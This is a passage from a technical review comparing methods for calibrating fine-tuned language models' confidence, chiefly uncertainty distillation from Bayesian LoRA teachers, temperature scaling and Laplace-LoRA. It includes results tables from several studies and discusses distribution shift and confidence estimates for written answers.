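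Vejendla and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training students on random subsets of BoolQ, their largest dataset, ranging from 5% to 100% of the training questions. ECE and NLL both worsened as the subset shrank from 100% to 10%. Accuracy generally fell too, though less regularly. Some of the worsening could have other causes. If the number of training steps stayed the same, a student with a tenth of the questions saw each one ten times as often. If the teacher also trained on the smaller subsets, its own calibration may have worsened.

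#### Adding paraphrased questions

For the four smaller datasets, Vejendla and colleagues doubled the number of training questions by using GPT-4o-mini to reword each one without changing its meaning. The BLoB teacher supplied the targets for the reworded questions, and the student never used true labels for them.

The table compares students with and without the paraphrases. The first two result columns show the teacher, first with a single pass at its mean weights and then with its usual average over ten weight samples. All figures are test ECE in percentage points.

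| Dataset | Teacher, mean weights | Teacher, averaged | Student, original questions | Student, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 15.43 | 9.93 | 13.00 | 9.24 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.41 | 5.41 | 9.01 | 4.76 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.91 | 2.70 | 4.86 | 4.49 |
| Winogrande-medium | 9.37 | 4.28 | 5.27 | 2.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.44 | 2.91 | 2.55 | – |
| BoolQ | 6.26 | 2.58 | 2.34 | – |

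When trained on only the original questions, the student was less well calibrated than the averaged teacher on all four smaller datasets. On Winogrande-small, averaging lowered the teacher's ECE by 5.5 points. The student's ECE was 2.4 points lower than that of the teacher's mean weights, so the student kept about 44% of the benefit. It kept 49% on ARC-Challenge, 81% on Winogrande-medium and almost none on ARC-Easy.

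With paraphrases, the student had a lower ECE than its teacher on three of the four datasets. NLL also fell, from 0.62 to 0.55 on Winogrande-small and from 0.58 to 0.52 on ARC-Challenge. The first version of the paper lists the same standard deviations for different results in two tables, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance. But the ECE improvements on Winogrande-small and ARC-Challenge are well above even the largest of those standard deviations for ECE, 1.16 points. The change on ARC-Easy is small enough to be chance.

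This comparison also explains why the revised paper gives conflicting ECEs for the Winogrande-small student trained with the KL loss. The higher ECE comes from training without paraphrases. The first version of the paper compared that ECE with the reverse KL student's, so the reverse KL student was probably trained without paraphrases too. If so, the two losses perform almost equally on that dataset.

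The paraphrases may have helped in several ways:

- They give the student more inputs on which it has to match the teacher.
- The teacher has not trained on the new wordings, so it may rely less on remembered answers and give more realistic targets.
- Over a fixed number of training steps, the student sees each wording half as often.

The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. If the memory explanation is correct, the teacher's average confidence should be lower on the reworded questions than on the original ones, which would be simple to test.

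New questions would probably help more than paraphrases of the original questions, because they cover new material and the teacher has not seen their answers. They would not need labels, so they could suit a developer who has many questions but few answers.

On OpenBookQA and BoolQ, the two datasets without paraphrases, distilling on the training set alone was enough to give the student slightly lower ECE and NLL than its teacher. But on the smaller datasets, the best results also relied on new questions produced by a second language model.

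### Does the student learn which questions are hard?

Since a student could achieve a low ECE just by learning the right average confidence, NLL offers a partial check. On two-option questions, a model with accuracy $a$ that gives every chosen answer a confidence of $a$ has an NLL of

$$-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a).$$

The table compares this constant-confidence score with the student's actual NLL on the three datasets whose questions have two options.

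| Dataset | Student's accuracy | NLL with constant confidence | Student's NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 77.6% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Winogrande-medium | 83.3% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

On BoolQ and Winogrande-medium, the student does better than any constant confidence, so it must have learned something about which questions are hard. On Winogrande-small, it does slightly worse than the best constant. Overconfidence also raises NLL, so the student may still rank its answers usefully there, but these figures do not show that it does.

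### Copying probabilities or answers

The student's confidence also depends on how much of the teacher's output is used in training. Suppose the teacher gives option A a probability of 0.8 on many similar questions. A developer could train the student on the full probabilities, on one answer sampled from those probabilities, or on the teacher's top answer. The table shows the confidence the student would learn from each target.

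| Target | Student that learns the general pattern | Student that memorizes each target |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One random answer per question | 0.8 | Close to 1 |
| Top answer | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

If the teacher gives answer A a probability of 80%, answers sampled at random from the teacher preserve that uncertainty on average, because 80% of them are A. But a student trained repeatedly on the same few hundred sampled answers can memorize them, just as it would memorize true labels. Training only on the teacher's top answer removes the uncertainty completely.

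#### Evidence from small classifiers

Cui and Pei trained students on the top answers of small classifiers and compared the entropy of their predictions, where lower entropy means more confidence. They used logistic regression and neural networks with one hidden layer. In each case, the student's accuracy was within two percentage points of the teacher's.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, teacher → student | Neural network, teacher → student |
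|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.125 → 0.132 | 0.024 → 0.043 |
| Breast cancer | 0.109 → 0.070 | 0.019 → 0.019 |
| Digits | 0.188 → 0.179 | 0.035 → 0.044 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.233 → 0.094 | 0.027 → 0.035 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.800 → 0.408 | 0.459 → 0.221 |

Cui and Pei conclude that these students largely preserve the teacher's uncertainty, because the ranges within one standard deviation of the two average entropies overlap in every case. But those standard deviations measure how much entropy varies between test examples, not the likely error in each average. Covertype has 10,000 test examples, so each average has a standard error of about 0.003, and the fall from 0.800 to 0.408 is far too large to be due to chance.

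Covertype is also the most informative of the five datasets. The teachers were only 72% and 81% accurate on it, compared with more than 90% on the others, so they had more uncertainty for the students to learn. The students' predictions had about half as much entropy as the teachers'. Entropy doesn't measure calibration, but if the teachers were well calibrated on Covertype, their students must have been overconfident.

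The logistic regression students could have lost even more entropy. A linear teacher's top answers are separated by linear boundaries, so a linear student can reproduce all of them and keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. Its remaining entropy depends on when training stops or on whatever else limits the size of its weights.

#### Evidence from language models

Cui and Pei also distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into ten smaller DistilGPT2 students that learned to answer biomedical questions. Each student trained on one answer per question, which GPT-2 generated randomly. The students' answers varied less than GPT-2's.

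They explain this with a theorem about entropy $H$. Let $p_T$ be the teacher's distribution over answers and $p_S$ the distribution of one student. If the average of many students' distributions has no more entropy than the teacher's, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \le H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \le H(p_T).$$

The first inequality holds because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. The second is the theorem's assumption. The theorem shows that a typical student is no more uncertain than the teacher if the students' averaged distribution is no more uncertain than the teacher's, but it does not explain why that condition should hold. Cui and Pei tested the condition using variation in the answers' meaning as a substitute for entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of questions.

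In another experiment, 20 students started with the same weights and learned from the same teacher answers. Their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei point out that the theorem does not apply when the teacher's answers are fixed, but the result still shows that training on a single answer does not always narrow the student's distribution.

Using more teacher answers per question helped the students learn which questions made the teacher's answers vary, but the students' uncertainty still only weakly followed the teacher's. Differences in the teacher's variability between questions accounted for 7% of the differences in the students' variability with one answer per question, 11% with three and 14% with five.

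### Copying a miscalibrated teacher

On Winogrande-small, the student with paraphrases was still almost as badly calibrated as its teacher. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 87%, compared with an accuracy of 78%. More unlabelled questions would bring the student closer to the teacher but would not correct the teacher's overconfidence.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, meaning the student had more trouble copying it. Beyond a certain point, better teachers produced students that were worse at predicting text. This may matter less for the uncertainty distillation experiments, where teacher and student both start from the same Llama-3.1-8B model.

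## Which approach gives more reliable confidence?

Distillation makes a fine-tuned model's confidence much more reliable, but the main multiple-choice experiments on it do not include temperature scaling. Other studies compare temperature scaling with Bayesian models like those used as teachers in distillation. The two often perform similarly on familiar questions, and both can leave large errors in confidence on unfamiliar ones.

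### Distillation compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test questions. The student models for the four smaller datasets also trained on paraphrased questions.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, BLoB teacher | ECE, student | NLL, ordinary fine-tuning | NLL, student |
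|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 17.02 | 9.93 | 9.24 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.35 | 5.41 | 4.76 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.00 | 2.70 | 4.49 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Winogrande-medium | 13.83 | 4.28 | 2.37 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.77 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| BoolQ | 8.69 | 2.58 | 2.34 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The student has a lower ECE than the ordinary model on every dataset, by between 36% on ARC-Easy and 83% on Winogrande-medium. It loses little or no accuracy, scoring between 0.3 points below the ordinary model and 1.7 points above it.

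In Zhao and colleagues' table, the student has the best ECE and NLL on all six datasets among methods that run the model once per question. They make this claim without limiting it to those methods, but Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE on Winogrande-small (4.18) and BoolQ (1.93). Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB), which adds random noise to the weights of an already trained LoRA model, also had a lower ECE on Winogrande-small (8.16) and ARC-Easy (2.44). The student had the lowest ECE of any method on the other three datasets. Its NLL was never more than 0.01 above the best, and on BoolQ it was far lower than Laplace-LoRA's (0.24 compared with 0.43).

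The earlier calculation with a constant confidence roughly estimates what held-out labels might have achieved on the same models. It gives every answer a confidence equal to the ordinary model's accuracy on held-out questions. That model is about as accurate as the student, so its NLL would be slightly lower than the student's on Winogrande-small and clearly higher on BoolQ. To compete with the student on BoolQ, a held-out correction has to preserve the differences in confidence between easy and hard questions, as temperature scaling is meant to do. The calculation doesn't account for any accuracy the model would lose by training on fewer examples.

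### Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling

The experiments by Yang and colleagues with Llama-2-7B come closest to the choice that a developer with a fixed number of labels faces. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\ \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

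The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sharply the model's predictions on the training questions change when the weights change. The number $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, so a larger $\lambda$ means a narrower prior. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a weight has an $F$ of 99, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. A weight that has no effect on the training predictions has an $F$ of zero and keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1.

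For 6 million LoRA weights, the full matrix would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the interactions between layers and build each layer's part of $F$ from two smaller matrices. They also assume that the logits change in proportion to small changes in the weights, so the logits for each question follow a normal distribution too. To get the model's prediction, they sample logits from this distribution and average the resulting probabilities.

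With two options, a standard approximation shows how this resembles temperature scaling. If the margin between the logits has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average probability is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi v}{8}}.$$

The variance acts as a temperature that differs from question to question. With a margin of 4, a standard deviation of 2 gives a temperature of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.92, while a standard deviation of 6 gives a temperature of 3.9 and a confidence of 0.74. Yang and colleagues found that sampling the logits worked better than approximations like this one, but the formula shows why Laplace-LoRA, unlike a single temperature, can lower confidence more on questions whose answers depend on weights that the training data left uncertain.

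#### Giving both methods held-out labels

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on 80% of each training set and held out the other 20%. They used the held-out labels to choose the best checkpoint, fit the temperature, and set Laplace-LoRA's $\lambda$. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
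| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Yang and colleagues call temperature scaling "very competitive". Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five of the six datasets, but the difference was less than two points on three of them. Its NLL was lower on all six, by 0.01 to 0.05.

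Temperature scaling did worst on Winogrande-small, where it left an ECE of 12.8 points. This may be partly because the 128 held-out questions were also used to choose the checkpoint. With so few questions, accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy probably did well partly by luck. Its accuracy on those questions is then higher than its accuracy on new ones, which makes the fitted temperature too low.

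#### Spending the same labels in different ways

Yang and colleagues also ran Laplace-LoRA without held-out labels. They trained on the whole training set for 5,000 steps and used the same set to choose $\lambda$. The next table compares that model with the temperature-scaled one. Both use the same total number of labels, but the temperature-scaled model is trained on only four fifths of them.

| Dataset | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA on all labels | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, Laplace-LoRA on all labels |
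|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 67.0% | 67.3% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.9% | 65.3% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.2% | 85.1% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande-medium | 73.7% | 73.4% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 77.7% | 78.9% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 85.8% | 86.1% | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Neither approach is better overall. Training on all the labels gives a lower NLL on four datasets and a higher one on two. Laplace-LoRA's largest advantage is on Winogrande-small, where its ECE is 2.1 points, compared with 12.8 for temperature scaling. On ARC-Easy, Winogrande-medium, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, the two methods' ECEs differ by at most 1.1 points.

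Holding back a fifth of the labels had little effect on the ordinary model's accuracy, which fell by 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.0 on OpenBookQA, and rose by 0.5 on ARC-Easy. These changes combine two effects, because the model with held-out labels trained on fewer examples but could stop training at a better point.

On Winogrande-small, training-only Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 31.2 points to 2.1. This is good evidence that a Bayesian model can sometimes produce reliable confidence estimates from training labels alone. However, later results with other models show that the method does not always work this well.

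### Results on newer models

Samplawski and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives ECE in percentage points on two of the standard datasets.

| Model size | ARC-Challenge, uncorrected | ARC-Challenge, temperature | ARC-Challenge, BLoB | OpenBookQA, uncorrected | OpenBookQA, temperature | OpenBookQA, BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
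| 0.6B | 36.3 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1.7B | 20.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 4B | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 8B | 7.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 14B | 5.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Temperature scaling and BLoB are within 1.5 points of each other, except for the smallest model on ARC-Challenge. But temperature scaling used 299 extra labels for ARC-Challenge and 500 for OpenBookQA, on top of the full training sets. BLoB does not need these extra labels to correct its confidence.

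Samplawski and colleagues argue that these datasets are a poor test of Bayesian fine-tuning because the larger models can already answer most of the questions. Fine-tuning therefore adds little, and the Bayesian methods become a complicated way of calibrating the model's existing knowledge.

#### How the Bayesian methods differ

Only some Bayesian methods corrected the overconfidence. The table shows Qwen3-8B's ECE in percentage points. ScalaBL is related to BLoB, but uses only as many random numbers for each adapted layer as that layer's LoRA rank. Each ensemble consists of ten separately trained LoRA models.

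| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 22.7 | 7.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| BLoB | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| ScalaBL | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Ensemble | 19.8 | 6.5 |
| TFB | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 18.9 | 42.9 |

TFB's weak results illustrate the danger of judging a correction by the training labels. TFB searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the NLL almost unchanged on a chosen set of examples, and Samplawski and colleagues used the training set. A model that has memorized its training answers has a very low NLL there, so even a small absolute increase is large in relative terms. The search may therefore stop at a noise level too low to correct the model's confidence on new questions.

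Laplace-LoRA had the opposite problem on ARC-Challenge, where it was severely underconfident. Its accuracy was 87.9%, so even complete certainty about every answer would have given an ECE of only 12.1 points. Its actual ECE of 42.9 points means that its average confidence was far below its accuracy, at about 45%. A student that copied this teacher would have the same problem.

BLoB can also become calibrated by learning too little. On Winogrande-small, ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen3-0.6B to 57.4% accuracy with an ECE of 40.1 points. BLoB's ECE was 1.6 points, but its accuracy was 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 59.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 53.4% with BLoB. BLoB's penalty for moving away from the pretrained model may have kept the small models from learning the task. Temperature scaling cannot cause this problem because it never changes the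 model's answers.

#### A problem with the Winogrande comparison

Winogrande appears to show a clear advantage for BLoB, particularly on medium-sized training sets. The table gives Qwen3-8B's ECE in percentage points.

| Training examples | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| 640 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 2,558 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 10,234 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

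However, temperature scaling did worse here than it should have. With two options, a very high temperature moves every probability close to 0.5 and the NLL close to 0.693. A temperature fitted on many questions like those in the test should therefore never give an NLL noticeably above 0.693. Yet the temperature-scaled Qwen3-0.6B had an NLL between 0.704 and 0.750, depending on the training set. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on 10,234 examples, scaling raised the NLL from 0.650 to 0.694, although a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged.

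Sampling error cannot explain this, because the temperature was fitted on 30,164 labels. Either the fitting procedure stopped at a poor value or the validation questions differ from the test questions. A difference is plausible because the validation questions come only from Winogrande's largest training set. If the models find those questions easier, the fitted temperature will be too low for the test questions. The Winogrande results therefore probably understate how well temperature scaling works when the validation questions resemble the test questions.

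#### Harder tasks

Samplawski and colleagues added tasks on which fine-tuning has more to teach the model. One of them tests active learning, in which the model helps choose which examples a person should label. It uses SymbolicRegressionQA, where the model matches a plotted curve to one of four formulas. The procedure starts with 10 labelled examples and repeats these steps:

1. Train the model from scratch on the labels collected so far.
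2. Measure its uncertainty on 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled examples.
3. Obtain labels for the 10 most uncertain examples and add them to the training set.

Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the ordinary model, and ScalaBL did especially well. BLoB did only about as well as dropout, a simpler method that randomly switches off parts of the LoRA layers on each of ten passes.

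This result favours distillation less than it may seem to. The Bayesian methods chose examples by how much their weight samples disagreed, which an ordinary student model cannot measure. Temperature scaling also suits this task poorly because it needs a validation set, and anyone who already had several hundred labels for that set would gain more by training on them than by adding ten new ones at a time.

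In another test, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and then added noise to the test images. Accuracy and NLL worsened for every method as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the ordinary model's wrong answers still had low entropy, meaning high confidence. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy on their wrong answers, but so did the temperature-scaled model. A high temperature raises entropy on clear images as well as noisy ones, so high entropy on wrong answers does not by itself show that a model is responding to the noise.

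Samplawski and colleagues conclude that collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature is probably simpler for a developer who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier. They found Bayesian methods most useful when pretraining provides little information about the task and there are few training examples.

### Bayesian-LoRA

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats both LoRA matrices as random but controls each through a much smaller random matrix. A small neural network reshapes the smaller matrix's distribution so that it need not be normal. When predicting, the model averages its predictions over four samples.

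The table compares it with temperature scaling on Llama-2-7B and gives ECE in percentage points. The temperature-scaling figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues published, so they are not a second measurement.

| Dataset | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, BLoB | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BLoB | NLL, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 12.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
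| ARC-Challenge | 4.6 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Winogrande-medium | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

BLoB has a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets and a lower ECE on five. Because BLoB is the student's teacher, this comparison is the most favourable to distillation. However, some of BLoB's advantage comes from its higher accuracy, which lowers NLL even if calibration stays the same. BLoB was more accurate than the temperature-scaled model by 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge and 3.8 on OpenBookQA.

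Bayesian-LoRA's results are harder to interpret. On Winogrande-small it has the lowest ECE of the three methods, but its NLL of 0.79 is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each option a probability of 0.5. A few extremely confident mistakes could produce this combination, since they add a lot to NLL and little to ECE.

The training recipe also makes it hard to credit the Bayesian part alone. Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the true answer slightly below 1 and so discourages extreme confidence by itself. They also stopped training when NLL on validation data was lowest, so their method still depends on held-out labels.

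Lin and colleagues also tested larger models that write out solutions to mathematics problems. Temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 12.2 to 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 8.96 to 8.94 for Qwen3-30B, while Bayesian-LoRA reached 5.81 and 6.32. The temperature-scaling baseline may have been weak, though. In a separate test on predicting Wikipedia text, scaling raised the NLL on the validation data from 1.76 to 1.78, which could not have happened if the temperature had been chosen to minimize NLL on that data.

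### What these comparisons imply for a student

The evidence comparing distilled students with temperature scaling is indirect. Yang and colleagues, Samplawski and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues tested temperature scaling against Bayesian models that average several predictions for each question or sample several sets of logits. A distilled student makes one prediction, which can only approximate that average.

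In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments, the student's ECE was within two points of its BLoB teacher's on all six datasets. If students of other models stay as close to their teachers, they should be about as well calibrated as a temperature-scaled model on the standard datasets, perhaps slightly better when the training set is small. But the student stayed this close partly because of the paraphrased questions. Without them, its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6 points above the teacher's, more than the usual difference between BLoB and temperature scaling on that dataset for the Qwen3 models.

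A direct test would give both approaches the same labelled examples. The held-out approach would train a model on 80% of them and fit a temperature on the rest, while distillation would train the teacher and student on all of them. The test would need to report accuracy and NLL as well as ECE.

### When the questions change

Both approaches adjust confidence using one source of questions, but a model in use may be given questions from other sources. To test the student under distribution shift, Zhao and colleagues trained it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on four other sets. Two are from ARC and contain similar school science questions. The other two contain college-level chemistry and physics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. ECE is in percentage points.

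| Test questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, BLoB teacher | ECE, student | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 9.77 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 14.45 | 5.61 | 5.51 | 81.5% | 78.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.78 | 2.48 | 4.88 | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| College chemistry | 32.46 | 16.67 | 13.74 | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| College physics | 38.41 | 12.78 | 15.66 | 42.4% | 39.6% |

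The student remains much better calibrated than the ordinary model on all four unfamiliar sets. It is also 2 to 6 points less accurate, although it was slightly more accurate on OpenBookQA. On physics, the student's ECE is 2.9 points higher than the teacher's, which is well within the variation between runs. On chemistry, it is 2.9 points lower, slightly more than the 2.8-point standard deviation of the student's results.

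The student is less confident on the college questions than on OpenBookQA, where its average confidence was between about 86% and 91%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on the college questions, its average confidence there was about 53% in chemistry and 55% in physics. Its confidence would then have fallen by roughly 35 points, while its accuracy fell by nearly 49. The ordinary model's average confidence on the same questions would have been about 80%, even though it got more than half of them wrong.

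The NLL shows that little information is left in these probabilities. Assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of four options gives an NLL of 1.39. The student did only slightly better, with 1.32 in chemistry and 1.34 in physics. The ordinary model scored 1.91 and 2.25, so a user would have done better to treat the four options as equally likely.

#### A fixed temperature on unfamiliar questions

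Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama-2-7B. They fitted a temperature on held-out OpenBookQA questions and applied it unchanged to the two ARC sets and four groups of MMLU subjects. The table also includes results for BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA from Lin and colleagues, who used the same set-up. All figures are ECE in percentage points.

| Test questions | Uncorrected | Fixed temperature | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
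|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 22.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Law | 28.4 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 16.5 |
| Health | 23.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

Lin and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that corrections applied after training often become less effective under distribution shift. In this test, the fixed temperature removed about a quarter of the ECE on OpenBookQA and between a fifth and just over a quarter on each unfamiliar set. It was nearly as effective on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but did not work very well on either. With about 990 held-out questions, sampling error should have been only about 1.3 points, so the 7.2 points of ECE left on OpenBookQA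 suggest that a single temperature suited this model poorly or that the fit was imperfect.

BLoB and the fixed temperature are about equal under distribution shift. Each has the lower ECE on three of the six unfamiliar sets, so BLoB's clear advantage over temperature scaling on OpenBookQA did not carry over to every new subject. The fixed temperature's results on the MMLU subjects varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4.6 to 6.0 points.

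Held-out labels also helped by showing when to stop training. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained on all of OpenBookQA for 5,000 steps, with no held-out labels for choosing a checkpoint. Before any correction, its ECE on the MMLU subjects was 7 to 18 points higher than that of the model whose checkpoint they had chosen on held-out questions. In computer science, it was 34.2 points compared with 22.0. Laplace-LoRA, using only the training set, reduced the 34.2 to 15.8, close to the 16.4 that the chosen checkpoint reached with a fixed temperature. In engineering, Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE from 38.4 to only 25.5 points, compared with 16.1 for the fixed temperature.

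Lin and colleagues' shift table mixes results from these two uncorrected models. Its uncorrected ARC and MMLU figures come from the model trained for 5,000 steps, while its temperature-scaled figures come from the other model. As a result, temperature scaling appears to halve the ECE in computer science, when it actually reduced the ECE by a quarter.

#### Why either correction can fail

A fixed temperature keeps working only if the model's margin changes with its accuracy. In the earlier worked example, the margin was always 4, the accuracy was 80%, and a temperature of 2.89 brought the confidence to 0.80. Suppose the model answers only 60% of questions correctly on a new subject. If the margin is still 4, the confidence is still 0.80, and the ECE rises from zero to 20 points. The correct temperature for the new subject would be 9.87. The old temperature would be correct only if the margin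 shrank to 1.17.

A Bayesian teacher can adapt its confidence to the new subject without new labels if its weight samples disagree more there. Under the approximation used for Laplace-LoRA, an average margin of 4 produces a confidence of 0.80 when the standard deviation of the margins is about 4.3, and 0.60 when it is about 15.7. The standard deviation would therefore have to grow almost fourfold to lower the confidence from 0.80 to 0.60, and nothing in the training data guarantees that it will. All the samples start from the same pretrained model, so they may share its errors about law or engineering and agree on the wrong answer.

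A student can be poorly calibrated even when its teacher adapts correctly, because matching the teacher on OpenBookQA does not determine the student's confidence on college physics. The student's results on chemistry and physics suggest that some of the teacher's lower confidence carries over, but they come from one base model and one training set.

#### Refitting with labels from the new subject

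The developer can correct for the change by refitting the temperature on a small set of labelled questions from the new subject. In the worked example, 25 questions would measure the accuracy of 60% with a standard error of about 10 points, and 100 questions would reduce the standard error to about 5. A temperature fitted on those 100 questions would usually be much better than the old one, which leaves an error of 20 points. The developer can reuse the same model, since only the temperature changes.

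The same labels can also correct a student's confidence. The student's ECE was about 14 points in chemistry and 16 in physics, while 100 labels would determine an average confidence near 40% to within about 5 points. Fitting a temperature to the student's logits would therefore probably help. It would not change the student's answers, so it would not fix the lower accuracy on the new questions, nor would it fix any errors in how the student ranks easy and hard questions.

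Distilling on unlabelled questions from the new subject would bring the student closer to its teacher, BLoB, but would still leave a large calibration error. BLoB's own expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.67 points in chemistry and 12.78 in physics.

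## Can the two approaches be used for written answers?

Both approaches can be adapted to written answers, but these have no option letters whose logits give the model's confidence. Instead, developers usually sample several answers to the same question and use how often each one appears as the measure of confidence. Held-out labels can be used to correct that frequency, and distillation can train a model to predict it without repeated sampling. Results so far are good on moderately hard mathematics and poor on very hard problems.

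### Why the probability of a sentence is not enough

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. This probability depends on the wording as well as the content. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, give the example of a model that can name Germany's capital in several ways, including in German. Suppose it writes "Berlin" with probability 0.5, "It's Berlin" with 0.3 and "The capital is Berlin" with 0.19. These add up to 0.99, so the model is 99% certain that the capital is Berlin, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5.

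Length has a similar effect. If every word fragment has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 fragments has a probability of 0.36 and one of 40 fragments has 0.13, even if both answers are right. Averaging over the fragments removes the effect of length but not of wording. Fitting a temperature on word fragments doesn't solve the problem either, because it calibrates the model's predictions of the next fragment, and much of the uncertainty in those predictions is about phrasing.

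Confidence is also harder to measure when a model writes out its reasoning. After a page of working that leads to 42, the model is almost certain to write 42 as its answer, whether or not the working is sound. The uncertainty is in which working the model produces, and it can't be measured from a single solution.

### Confidence as agreement

The quantity a developer wants is the total probability of all the texts that give the same answer $a$. Nobody can list every such text, but sampling $N$ responses gives an estimate:

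$$f(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{response } n \text{ gives answer } a]$$

If Berlin is the answer in 14 of 20 responses, however it is worded, the confidence in Berlin is 0.7. The standard error of a share near 0.7 is about 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.05 with 100.

Counting answers requires a rule for which ones are the same. For mathematics, a program can convert answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 to a standard form. For answers of a word or two, ignoring punctuation and capitalization may be enough. Longer answers need a second model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Its mistakes affect the confidence, because the share is too low when it splits one answer into two groups and too high when it merges two different answers.

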